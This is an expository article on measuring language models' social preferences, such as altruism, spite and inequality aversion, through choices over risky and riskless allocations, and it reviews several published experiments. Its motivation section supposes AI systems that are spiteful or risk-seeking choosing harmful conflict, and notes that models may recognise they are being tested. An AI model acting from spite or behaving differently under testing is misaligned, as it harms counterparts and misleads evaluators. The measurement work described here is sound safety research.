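# Measuring the social preferences of AI agents with choices over risky allocations

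## Allocations, lotteries and utility functions

A social preference is a preference that depends on what others receive as well as on one's own payoff. Economists and psychologists study such preferences in people by letting them divide money between themselves and somebody else, and researchers now put the same kind of choice to AI agents built on large language models. The choice can also involve chance. Suppose an agent must take one of two lotteries, each of which pays points to the agent and to a third party who has no say in the matter:

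- Lottery L: with a 50% chance the agent gets 10 and the third party 0; otherwise both get 0.
- Lottery M: with a 40% chance both get 10; otherwise both get 0.

An agent that values only its own points takes L, whatever its attitude to risk, because L offers a better chance of the same prize. An agent that takes M lowers its own chance of winning by ten percentage points so that the third party can win too. It gives up 1 expected point of its own for 4 of the third party's, which suggests that it values a point for the third party at least a quarter as much as one of its own. The agent may like the third party to have more, or it may dislike ending up with 10 while the third party has nothing. Distinguishing these motives requires a utility function and further choices.

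An allocation is a pair (x, y), where the choosing agent receives x and the third party receives y. A lottery over allocations, or risky allocation, is a list of allocations with nonnegative probabilities that sum to one. For example, the lottery L gives (10, 0) with probability 0.5 and (0, 0) with probability 0.5. Much of the research on language models uses riskless allocations or lotteries that pay only the model, and neither provides evidence about risky allocations.

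Mixing two lotteries means picking one with a random device and then running it. The result is itself a lottery. For example, an even mixture of L and M gives (10, 0) with probability 0.25, (10, 10) with probability 0.2 and (0, 0) with probability 0.55.

### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that ties choices between lotteries to a utility function. It rests on four axioms:

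- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. In symbols, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for any α above 0 and up to 1.

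The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences would accept a series of trades that each look good to it, yet end up worse off. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would accept no chance of them, however small. Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, and people violate it in well-known experiments such as the Allais paradox. Experiments are also needed to find out whether language models obey it.

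*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) sets out the theorem in a form that a computer can check. Its version of continuity also covers ties, including the case where p and q are the same lottery. This conflicts with independence, under which p is strictly better than any mixture of p with something worse. Continuity therefore needs strict preferences throughout, as in the list above.

An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it attached a number u to every outcome and ranked lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities:

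EU(p) = Σ p(x, y) · u(x, y)

The proof constructs the utilities from choices, so it also shows how to measure them. If an agent's best allocation is (10, 10) and its worst is (0, 0), we assign them utilities 1 and 0. The utility of an allocation in between, such as (10, 0), is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having it for sure and a lottery that yields the best allocation with probability p and the worst one otherwise. This p is called the probability equivalent of (10, 0), and under the axioms there is exactly one. If it is 0.8, then u(10, 0) = 0.8.

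Independence lets us replace the (10, 0) in lottery L with the lottery that the agent finds equally good. L then becomes a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of (10, 10), with (0, 0) otherwise, which is lottery M. An agent with a probability equivalent of 0.8 is therefore indifferent between L and M, while an agent with a lower value chooses M and one with a higher value chooses L. Every other lottery over these allocations reduces in the same way to a single chance of the best allocation, and that chance is its expected utility. The experimenter cannot assume that (10, 10) is the best allocation, though, because a spiteful agent ranks (10, 0) above it.

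The ends of the scale were arbitrary. Li also proves that two functions u and v represent the same preferences over lotteries only if v = cu + d, with c greater than zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they have different zeros and units but describe the same temperatures. One therefore cannot compare two agents' utilities by comparing their numbers. A change of scale does preserve the ratio between two differences in utility. For the agent above, going from (0, 0) to (10, 0) brings 80% of the gain from (0, 0) to (10, 10) on every permissible scale, and the weight that an agent gives to another's payoff is a ratio of this kind. Choices among sure allocations reveal only the order of the allocations, so lotteries are needed to learn how far apart they are in utility.

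None of the axioms requires selfishness. An agent may be generous, envious or spiteful and satisfy all four.

### Answers that vary

The theorem describes an agent with one settled answer to each question. A language model normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may produce L on one occasion and M on the next. Random utility models make room for this. In such a model the agent chooses the option with the higher utility more often, but not always, as if a random disturbance were added to each utility before the choice. With disturbances of one convenient shape (the extreme-value distribution), the probability of choosing M over L takes the logit form:

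P(M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[EU(M) − EU(L)]))

The parameter λ measures how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. If M is worth one unit more than L, the agent chooses M 50% of the time when λ = 0, 73% when λ = 1 and 95% when λ = 3. Doubling every utility and halving λ leaves every probability unchanged, so only the product of λ and the utilities can be estimated from choices. Researchers therefore fix the unit, for instance by counting one point of the agent's own payoff as one unit of utility.

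Some models' choice probabilities can be read directly, so there is no need to ask the same question hundreds of times. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, did this with eight language models. They took the probability of each permitted answer's first token (the unit of text that a model predicts) and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. In the two-player game they studied, the models' default choices were much closer to deterministic than people's. This makes utility differences hard to estimate, because if an agent always chooses M, we learn that M has the higher utility but almost nothing about how much higher. Some of the variation in choices may also be unrelated to utility. Reversing the order of the options changed the models' scores on a test of social preferences, and the logit formula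 above does not account for this unless a term for position is added.

### Three descriptions of a social preference

The simplest utility function over allocations is a weighted sum:

u = x + wy

The number w is the weight the agent puts on the third party's points. It is positive for altruism, zero for indifference and negative for spite. An agent with w = 0.25 gives up at most a quarter of a point to bring the third party one point, and an agent with w = −0.25 gives up at most the same amount to take one away. In the opening example, the expected utility of L is 5 and that of M is 4 + 4w, so M is better when w exceeds 1/4.

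Under the logit formula, the log odds of choosing one lottery over another are λΔx + λwΔy, where Δx and Δy are the differences in the two parties' expected payoffs. A researcher who varies both differences independently can estimate the two coefficients and divide the second by the first, which cancels the unknown λ and leaves w. This assumes that the agent is risk-neutral. An agent whose utility is a curved function of the same sum x + wy ranks all sure allocations as a risk-neutral agent would, but ranks some lotteries differently.

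A single weight also implies that the agent's attitude to the other is the same whether the other is richer or poorer, and for many people this is false. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a function for people who dislike a gap between payoffs, whichever side is ahead. For two parties it is:

U = x − a·max(y − x, 0) − b·max(x − y, 0)

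The second term is the loss from being behind, and the third is the loss from being ahead. At most one of them is nonzero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that b is at least 0 and less than 1. At b = 0.5, an agent that is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At b = 1, it would be willing to throw a dollar away just to shrink its lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on a. At a = 4, an agent that is behind is willing to give up one dollar if this costs the other 1.25 dollars, and they think behaviour in bargaining experiments shows that some people are like this.

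The formula can be rearranged to compare it with the weighted sum. When the agent is ahead, U = (1 − b)x + by, so it acts as if its weight on the third party were b/(1 − b). When it is behind, U = (1 + a)x − ay, and the weight is −a/(1 + a). An agent with a = 4 and b = 0.5 therefore has a weight of 1 when ahead and −0.8 when behind. Because inequality aversion looks like generosity when the agent is ahead and like spite when it is behind, an experiment in which the third party is always better off cannot distinguish an inequality-averse agent from a spiteful one.

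Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people have a negative b, meaning that they like to be ahead, but restricted b to exclude them because such people had virtually no effect on the equilibria of the games in question. A researcher looking for spite has to drop that restriction and allow b to be negative.

Both functions are piecewise linear, which limits the choices they can predict in the dictator game, where one party alone decides how to divide a sum between itself and another. With a weight below 1, the weighted sum predicts that the dictator keeps everything. The Fehr–Schmidt function predicts the same for b below 0.5 and an equal split for b above 0.5. Neither predicts a gift of 30% unless the agent is exactly indifferent. Fehr and Schmidt concede that dictator experiments suggest a sizeable fraction of people have a nonlinear aversion to being ahead.

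Psychologists mostly describe the same thing with an angle. In the Slider Measure of Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, a person answers six items. Each item is a line of allocations between two endpoints, such as (100, 50) and (50, 100), and the person marks the allocation that he or she likes best. The score uses the average x and the average y over the six choices:

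angle = arctan[(average y − 50) / (average x − 50)]

Someone who always maximizes their lead over the other, for example, averages 90 for themselves and 38.3 for the other, which gives arctan(−11.7/40), or −16.26 degrees. A perfectly selfish person scores between −7.82 and 7.82, depending on how they break a tie in the item where x is always 85. Someone who maximizes the sum of the payoffs scores between 37.09 and 52.91, and someone who gives the other as much as possible scores 61.39. Murphy and colleagues placed the boundaries halfway between neighbouring types. A person counts as altruistic above 57.15 degrees, prosocial from 22.45 to 57.15, individualistic from −12.04 to 22.45, and competitive below −12.04. Saponara and colleagues used the same formula and boundaries for language models.

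When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, their two angles had a correlation of 0.915. But although the angle is given to two decimals, it is a coarse measure, at least for an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the two payoffs. Such an agent always chooses one end of the line, so its angle changes in jumps as the weight changes. Across the six items, every weight on the other's payoff between 0 and about 0.41 yields an angle of 7.82 degrees, and every weight between 0 and about −0.43 yields −7.82. An agent that would pay 40 cents to destroy a dollar of somebody else's money therefore counts as individualistic, because the competitive category begins only at weights below about −0.43.

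The angle also doesn't reliably separate two prosocial motives, minimizing the gap between the payoffs and maximizing their sum. A person who always minimizes the gap scores 37.48, which is within the range for maximizing the sum. To separate the two motives, Murphy and colleagues added nine items that all cross the line of equal payoffs. Of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to minimizing the gap and 45% were closer to maximizing the sum.

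### Two menus

Two very simple choices are enough for much of this. In both, the agent's own payoff is 8 whichever option it picks, so self-interest gives it no reason to prefer either.

| Agent | (8, 8) or (8, 12) | (8, 8) or (8, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (w = 0) | indifferent | indifferent |
| Altruistic (w > 0) | (8, 12) | (8, 8) |
| Inequality-averse (a > 0, b > 0) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |
| Spiteful (w < 0) | (8, 8) | (8, 4) |

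The first menu separates the altruist from the rest. The inequality-averse agent refuses (8, 12) because it would fall behind, with a utility of 8 − 4a, and the spiteful agent refuses it because the third party would gain. Only the second menu separates these two agents. The inequality-averse agent values (8, 4) at 8 − 4b, less than the 8 it gets from equality, so it refuses, while the spiteful agent accepts. The table omits the pattern in which an agent picks the unequal allocation both times, (8, 12) in the first menu and (8, 4) in the second. None of the motives in the table produces this pattern, and if a language model showed it, we would have reason to suspect that the model was guessing or had misread the question.

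A model that guesses will produce each of the four patterns, including the spiteful one, a quarter of the time, so the menus are useful only when repeated with different numbers. They also show the sign of a motive but not its strength, because the agent can act on it without giving up any of its own points. Measuring strength requires choices where acting on the motive lowers the agent's own payoff. An agent that takes (7, 4) over (8, 8) gives up one point to remove four from the other party, which under the weighted sum requires a w below −1/4.

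### Why measure this in AI

The interest in spite comes largely from a worry about conflict between AI systems. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants the harm for its own sake, whereas a threat or a punishment may serve another end. A negative w is narrower because it concerns only payoffs, and the two coincide where the other party wants the payoff. According to the Center, harmful conflict arises when agents take a gamble without knowing how their counterpart will bargain. Spite makes the gamble more attractive by making conflict less bad for the agent or winning more rewarding.

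Moderate spite can make an agent fight when a selfish agent would settle. Suppose two systems can settle at (5, 5), but if the first one fights, the outcome is equally likely to be (8, 0) or (0, 4). Fighting gives the first system 4 on average, so a selfish, risk-neutral agent settles. Under the weighted sum, settling is worth 5 + 5w and fighting 4 + 2w, so the agent fights when w is below −1/3. At w = −0.4 it fights, although it would be classed as individualistic on the Slider Measure. This happens because fighting lowers the other side's average payoff by three points and the agent's by only one. If the expected losses were equal, only a weight below −1 would make the agent fight, so moderate spite is dangerous mainly where a fight hurts the opponent more than the agent.

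Risk-seeking, as well as spite, can lead to that choice. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, also for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes it as a preference for policies that increase the variance of the resources an agent ends up with. Conflict will usually increase that variance, so Taylor expects risk-seeking agents to be more willing to fight. In the example, a selfish agent with the utility function u = x² gets a utility of 25 from settling and 32 on average from fighting, so it fights without any ill will. An observer who sees only the fight cannot tell whether spite or risk-seeking caused it. Taylor also lists vengefulness, which is spite towards those who the system believes have wronged it. None of the three descriptions above can express vengefulness, because none has a term for what the other party did earlier.

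These are conceptual arguments, and nobody has yet shown that a score on such a test predicts conflict between powerful systems. Taylor acknowledges that researchers cannot simulate the high-stakes situations faithfully enough to check. Taylor also says that a system has a preference for a consequence only if it chooses actions that it believes will bring that consequence about, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training.

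A second reason for the measurements is methodological. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that researchers should stop judging cooperativeness by having models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. She proposes measuring individual properties of agents instead, including altruism, "positional preferences" (such as spite) and consistency. The well-known games appear in the training data, models may recognize that they are being tested, and a model that is bad at strategy may cooperate by mistake. Choices over allocations avoid the last problem, because the third party makes no move for the model to anticipate, but they do less about the first two.

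Studying agents one at a time, with a passive third party, does not reveal interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 conference paper that develops the same proposal, calls for measuring these too. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects the motives of current models to come mainly from fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour. If so, a weight measured today is probably a poor guide to agents that developers train for other purposes, and it may be more useful to track how the weight changes as agents become more goal-directed and harder to exploit.

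## What choices without risk show about models

The simplest test for a social preference involves no risk. The agent divides a budget between itself and a third party, and the experimenter varies the price of giving. The experimenter can then check whether a single ranking of allocations could explain all the agent's choices. Economists developed this method for people, so we can compare the models' results with human ones.

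### Budgets, prices and consistency

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 economics students tokens to divide between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. Each token was worth between 1 and 4 points, often more to one student than to the other. In one task, the student had 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. Each point paid ten cents, and the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision.

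Such a task is easier to describe with prices. If a token buys 2 points for the third party, each of those points costs half a token. With m tokens and prices (p, q), the agent can choose any allocation (x, y) for which px + qy = m.

An agent reveals a preference for allocation A over B when it chooses A from a budget that would also have paid for B. If it also reveals a preference for B over C, it has indirectly revealed a preference for A over C, and longer chains work the same way. If an agent has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or indirectly, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that it never choose B from a budget in which A would have cost strictly less.

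The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that each choice maximizes within its budget. This result, known as Afriat's theorem, lets us test whether an agent maximizes some utility function without guessing the function's formula.

The following two choices are a violation because no increasing utility function produces both. An agent has 100 tokens to buy points for itself and a third party. When a point costs one token for the agent and two for the third party, it chooses (20, 40), or 20 points for itself and 40 for the third party. When the prices are reversed, it chooses (40, 20), so it buys more points for whichever party is more expensive to pay. Each choice uses the whole budget, but the rejected allocation would have cost only 40 + 2 × 20 = 80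 tokens, leaving 20 to spare. The agent has therefore revealed a preference for each allocation over the other.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such violations are. To compute it, we shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size when we check what else the agent could have afforded, and find the largest e at which no violation remains. In the example, the rejected allocation costs 80 tokens. For any e above 0.8, the agent could still have bought it with tokens left over, so the violation remains. At e = 0.8 it disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8. Andreoni and Miller treat values below 0.95 as serious, a convention they take from the economist Hal Varian that has no deeper justification.

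A perfect CCEI of 1 can come from a mechanical rule that involves no comparison of outcomes. For example, an agent that ignores prices and always spends half of its 100 tokens on each party chooses (50, 25) at prices (1, 2) and (25, 50) at prices (2, 1). Each allocation would cost 125 tokens at the other prices, so the choices do not conflict and the CCEI is 1. Adding more budgets would not change this, because splitting the tokens equally maximizes the Cobb–Douglas function u = xy. The amounts spent on the two parties, px and qy, add up to 100, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. An agent that always spends 30% of its tokens on the third party also scores 1, because it maximizes x^0.7 · y^0.3.

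The test also can't distinguish spite from selfishness. On these budgets, the agent can give the third party points only by giving up some of its own, so an agent that puts negative weight on the third party's points keeps all its tokens, as a selfish agent does, and both score 1.

### The human results

Of the 176 students, 18 violated at least one of the revealed-preference axioms, but only three had a CCEI below 0.95. To check that the test was not too easy to pass, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 subjects who chose at random. Of these simulated subjects, 78.1% violated the axioms on the eight budgets that all students saw, and 94.7% did on the eleven budgets of the last session.

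The students gave more when tokens were worth more to the recipient relative to the giver. On average, they gave 14.8 of 40 tokens when a token was worth four times as much to the recipient as to the giver, and 3.4 when it was worth a quarter as much. At equal value, they gave away 23% of the budget.

The students behind these averages behaved very differently from one another. Forty kept everything (maximizing x), 25 always equalized the two payoffs (maximizing the smaller of x and y), and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it (maximizing x + y). These three groups made up 43% of the sample. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these types, which made 47% of all students selfish, 30% equalizers and 22% maximizers of the total.

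To look for spite, the experimenters gave the students in the last session some choices in which the two payoffs rose and fell together. The experimenters fixed the division of the tokens, and the student set the value of every token, for both people, between 0 and 10 cents. With 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the other person, the highest value paid $1 and $13, and any lower value paid both of them less. Under the weighted sum x + wy, a weight below −1/13 is enough to make somebody choose zero, so the task is sensitive to even mild spite. But a dislike of having less than the other person has the same effect. Across choices of this kind, 23% of the students had preferences that did not increase in both payoffs.

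Eight or eleven choices provide little data for estimating one person's utility function. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) displayed the budgets graphically on a computer, which let them collect many more choices from each person. In an earlier version of the paper, Kariv and Markovits (2005) reported that standard demand theory accounts very well for the choices. The preferences they recovered ranged from utilitarian (maximizing the total) through Rawlsian (maximizing the smaller payoff) to perfectly selfish. The 2007 paper also includes an experiment with budgets for three people, which separates the willingness to give up one's own money from views about how to divide money among others. Choices about dividing money among others may suit language models better, since they do not depend on whether a payoff to the model means anything to it.

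### GPT-3.5 and the budget test

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the budget test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The model is long out of date, but the study remains a good illustration of what a high score can establish. The prompt told the model to be "a human decision maker" and to choose what it liked most. In each of four domains the model then divided 100 points 25 times, at randomly generated exchange rates:

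- between itself and another person;
- between two risky assets;
- between a payment today and one a month later;
- between meat and tomatoes.

Chen and colleagues ran each set of 25 tasks 100 times. They also gave 347 Americans the same tasks or variants of them.

In the social domain, 81 of the model's 100 runs contained no violation of GARP. The mean CCEI was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people. By contrast, 99.9% of simulated subjects who chose at random violated GARP, so the model was not answering at random. It may still have been following a mechanical rule, as the study's estimates suggest.

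Chen and colleagues fitted the function u = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ) to the choices, where x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other person's. The parameter α is the relative weight on the agent's own payoff, and ρ describes how readily the agent shifts spending towards the party whose payoff is cheaper to raise. At ρ = 1 the agent maximizes a weighted total, near ρ = 0 it behaves like the Cobb–Douglas agent above, and at very negative ρ it nearly equalizes the two payoffs. The pooled estimates were α = 0.735 and ρ = 0.330 for people, and α = 0.512 and ρ = 0.520 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 thus appears to give another person's payoff almost as much weight as its own.

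The other domains cast doubt on this reading:

| Domain | GPT-3.5: α | GPT-3.5: ρ | People: α | People: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self and other | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Two risky assets | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| Today and next month | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |

GPT-3.5's estimates are close to one half in all four domains. The simple rule of dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates gives exactly α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, whatever the goods are. If a point buys two units of the first good and one of the second, the rule puts two thirds of the points on the first, which also maximizes √x + √y. GPT-3.5 may well have followed something close to this rule in every domain. If so, the α of 0.512 reflects how the model handled exchange rates and is little evidence of how it weighs other people.

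The model's consistency also depended on how the task was presented. Chen and colleagues restated the exchange rates as points per unit instead of units per point. This didn't change the budgets, but the mean CCEI in the social domain fell to 0.698. The rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity went from −0.951 to +0.267, so the model tended to buy more for the more expensive party, like the agent in the worked violation. When it had to pick from eleven listed options, the mean CCEI was 0.871. Chen and colleagues suggest that under the unfamiliar wording the model fell back on splitting equally, an idea common in texts about dividing things. This can't be the whole explanation, because splitting the points exactly in half every time would have given a CCEI of 1.

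### Ten open-weight models in a dictator game

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most are fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. This experiment has no prices, and the model offers a second player a share of a pot.

The rules differ slightly from the usual dictator game. The second player may accept or reject the offer, but a rejection leaves the whole pot with the model, so the model maximizes its money by offering nothing. As a benchmark, Cook and colleagues used a "pie game" in which the model divides the pot in two and the second player picks a part first, so even a selfish model should divide it equally. The eight models that played the pie game mostly did so.

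Cook and colleagues worded the dictator game in three ways. The model advised player A, played as player A in a story told in the third person, or was addressed directly as a player. The table gives the estimated share offered under each wording when the prompt did not ask for reasons; the size of the pot made almost no difference. It also gives the estimated parameters of the Fehr–Schmidt function, converted from the logarithms that Cook and colleagues report. The parameter a is the aversion to being behind, and b is the aversion to being ahead.

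| Model | Adviser | Player A | Addressed directly | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
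| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

As player A, eight of the ten models offered about half, roughly twice the 23% that Andreoni and Miller's students gave away at equal prices. Gemma 3 offered nothing under any wording but had split the pie evenly, so it evidently distinguished the two games. If a model offers half in both games, we can't tell whether it is being fair or has a habit of answering 0.5.

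The gap between advisers and players is large in three of the models. Cook and colleagues see it as evidence that the assigned role matters. But of the three prompts, only the adviser's included a reminder that player A wants as many points as possible. The role and the stated goal changed together, so either could have caused the gap.

The models may also have misunderstood the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 wrote that it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both remarks make sense in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but here a rejection gives the proposer everything. A model that confuses the two games may offer half out of caution, in which case its offer doesn't show how much it values the other player's payoff.

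### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues conclude that all the models they have estimates for, except Llama 4 Maverick, are notably more averse to inequality than people are. Their human figures, 0.42 and 0.49, come from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. Cook and colleagues use α for aversion to being ahead and β for aversion to being behind, while Fehr and Schmidt used the letters the other way round, so it is unclear which human figure measures which aversion. This hardly matters for the comparison, because the estimates for the models other than Llama 4 Maverick exceed both figures.

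The estimates are suspiciously large, though. For eight of the nine models, b is between 1.48 and 3.68, well above 1, the value at which an agent would throw money away to shrink its lead. The game never gave the models a chance to do this.

The trouble is that offers in this game cannot determine the parameters. Cook and colleagues use a logit model with a noise level s, which is the inverse of the λ in the logit formula introduced earlier. As long as the offer is below half, raising it by one percentage point of the pot changes utility by (2b − 1)/100. Above half, it lowers utility by (2a + 1)/100. The logit model divides both changes by s, so the frequencies of the different offers depend on only two quantities:

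(2b − 1)/s and (2a + 1)/s

The offers determine only two quantities, so they can't identify b, a and s separately. Phi 4's estimates are b = 1.48, a = 1.82 and s = 0.31. If we divide s by four and adjust the other parameters to match, we get b = 0.75, a = 0.08 and s = 0.08, which predict the same offers apart from rounding. With these values, Phi 4 is much less averse to being behind than people are. We can still conclude that a model whose offers peak at half must have a b above 1/2, which is higher than both human averages. We learn almost nothing about a, because any inequality-averse agent avoids offering more than half, whatever its a.

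Cook and colleagues also describe the preferences as consistent because the share offered doesn't depend on the size of the pot, but a fixed rule of offering half would have the same property. They acknowledge that the Fehr–Schmidt function is flexible enough to fit practically any behaviour in this game, so a good fit doesn't test rationality the way GARP does.

### Masks and control vectors

The models' explanations often referred to the academic literature on such games. Cook and colleagues therefore rewrote the dictator game to disguise it, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount p on a position. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price, so any discount is a gift, as in the original game.

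Offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency versions. Phi 4 recommended giving 52% when it acted as an adviser in the original game, but its offers were about 16% and 6% in two versions where a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent.

Cook and colleagues offer two explanations. Masking may draw the models away from what they have read about dictator games, and it may increase the social distance between the parties, which makes people less generous too. Their results give the second explanation little support. In one version, a traveller sells leftover yen to either an acquaintance or a best friend. The friendship made no significant difference in any of the five models tested, and Phi 4 still gave away 53%. Gemma 3 became more generous when the game was masked, giving nothing in the original game and about 13% in the landlord versions.

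The masked prompts give the model a different task, in which it advises a trader and has no pot of its own to divide. A trader who gives a discount for no reason is making a business mistake, so the model's answers to these prompts don't reveal a real, selfish preference that politeness otherwise hides.

Personas had less influence. Cook and colleagues assigned the models 60 fictional identities, each with an age, an occupation and a short biography. The identity accounted for about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but for no more than 6% in any of the other six models compared.

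Control vectors change a model's internal activations. To construct one, Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" in one and "fair and equitable agent" in the other, and recorded how the activations differed between the two. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model was playing. Adding it in the selfish direction moved offers in the dictator game towards zero, and adding it in the opposite direction moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made egalitarian offers when the multiple was extreme. The prompt pairs all came from the currency-trading version, so the effect carried over from one description of the game to another.

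Developers of these models can thus make the offers more or less fair without retraining. It is less clear whether the vector changes a preference. It comes from prompts that tell the model to be rational or fair, so adding it may have much the same effect as giving that instruction.

### Choosing between two allocations

Dividing a pot, like the budget method, can't distinguish a selfish agent from a spiteful one, because both keep everything. When Gemma 3 gives nothing, it could be either. A choice between two allocations, such as (8, 8) and (8, 4), can distinguish them.

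In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) used such menus, with payoffs of 0, 200, 400 or 600 points for each party. A revised version of the study covers eight models available by 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama and Mistral models. Each model made 1,200 choices. Leng and Yuan then estimated how well four motives predicted these choices: a higher payoff for oneself, a larger lead over the other party, a smaller gap between the two payoffs, and a larger total.

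The coefficient for wanting a larger lead, which would capture spite, was close to zero in most models. Self-interest influenced the models' choices but didn't fully explain them, and most models also moderately favored the larger total. More capable models were less self-interested in the GPT and Mistral families but more self-interested in the Llama family, which is evidence against a simple link between capability and generosity, at least in models of that period.

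The method records which option a motive favours but not by how much. Giving up 200 points so that the other party gains 600 counts the same as giving up 400 for the same gain. The coefficients therefore show which motives matter but do not give the weight w.

In further games, Leng and Yuan told the models how the other player had behaved earlier. All models except Mistral 7B were more likely to choose the option that was better for the other player if that player had been helpful than if they had done harm. As with vengefulness, no utility function over the two payoffs alone can represent this dependence on past behavior.

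### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose we had perfect data from an agent that understands every task, has a real stake in its own payoff and never contradicts itself. Its choices among sure allocations would show how it ranks them, and therefore the rate at which it trades its own points for the third party's. They would not show how much more utility it gets from one allocation than from another, which affects its choices when there is risk.

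The choices of the agent that halves its tokens fit u = xy and u = √(xy) equally well, because both functions put all allocations in the same order. But the two functions predict different choices between (60, 60) for sure and a coin toss that yields either (100, 100) or (0, 0). Under u = xy, the sure allocation is worth 3,600 and the coin toss 5,000 on average, so the agent gambles. Under u = √(xy), the values are 60 and 50, so the agent takes the sure allocation.

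If an agent's answers vary, we can estimate differences in its utility by repeating a riskless choice many times, but only relative to the noise in its answers, and only if we model that noise correctly. To learn whether the agent's utility is xy or √(xy) without relying on noise, we need to offer it lotteries.

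## What lotteries add and how to design them

Lotteries let us measure the strength of a preference, because we can vary a probability until the agent is indifferent between two options. Even an agent that always gives the same answer to the same question switches from one option to the other at some probability.

### From probabilities to utilities

Suppose an agent faces the allocations (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). If it prefers 100 points for itself to nothing, we can set u(0, 0) = 0 and u(100, 0) = 1, because the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. That leaves u(0, 100) to measure, which is the agent's utility when the third party gets 100 points.

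The agent should first rank the three allocations as certain outcomes, since the ranking determines which lottery to offer. The middle-ranked allocation becomes the sure option, and the other two become the lottery's prizes.

Suppose the agent ranks (0, 100) between (100, 0), which has utility 1, and (0, 0), which has utility 0. The agent then chooses between a sure (0, 100) and a lottery that gives (100, 0) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. The expected utility of the lottery is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If the agent is indifferent when p = 0.4, then u(0, 100) = 0.4.

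This question fails for a spiteful agent, which prefers (0, 0) to (0, 100) and so takes the lottery even when p is zero. We learn that u(0, 100) is negative but not how negative. For this agent (0, 0) is in the middle, so we offer a sure (0, 0) against a lottery that gives (100, 0) with probability q and (0, 100) otherwise. At the point of indifference:

0 = q × 1 + (1 − q) × u(0, 100), so u(0, 100) = −q/(1 − q)

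If q is 0.2, the utility is −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. An agent so generous that it prefers (0, 100) to (100, 0) needs a third version of the question.

| Agent's ranking | Sure option | Lottery | u(0, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0), then (0, 100), then (0, 0) | (0, 100) | (100, 0) with probability p, else (0, 0) | p |
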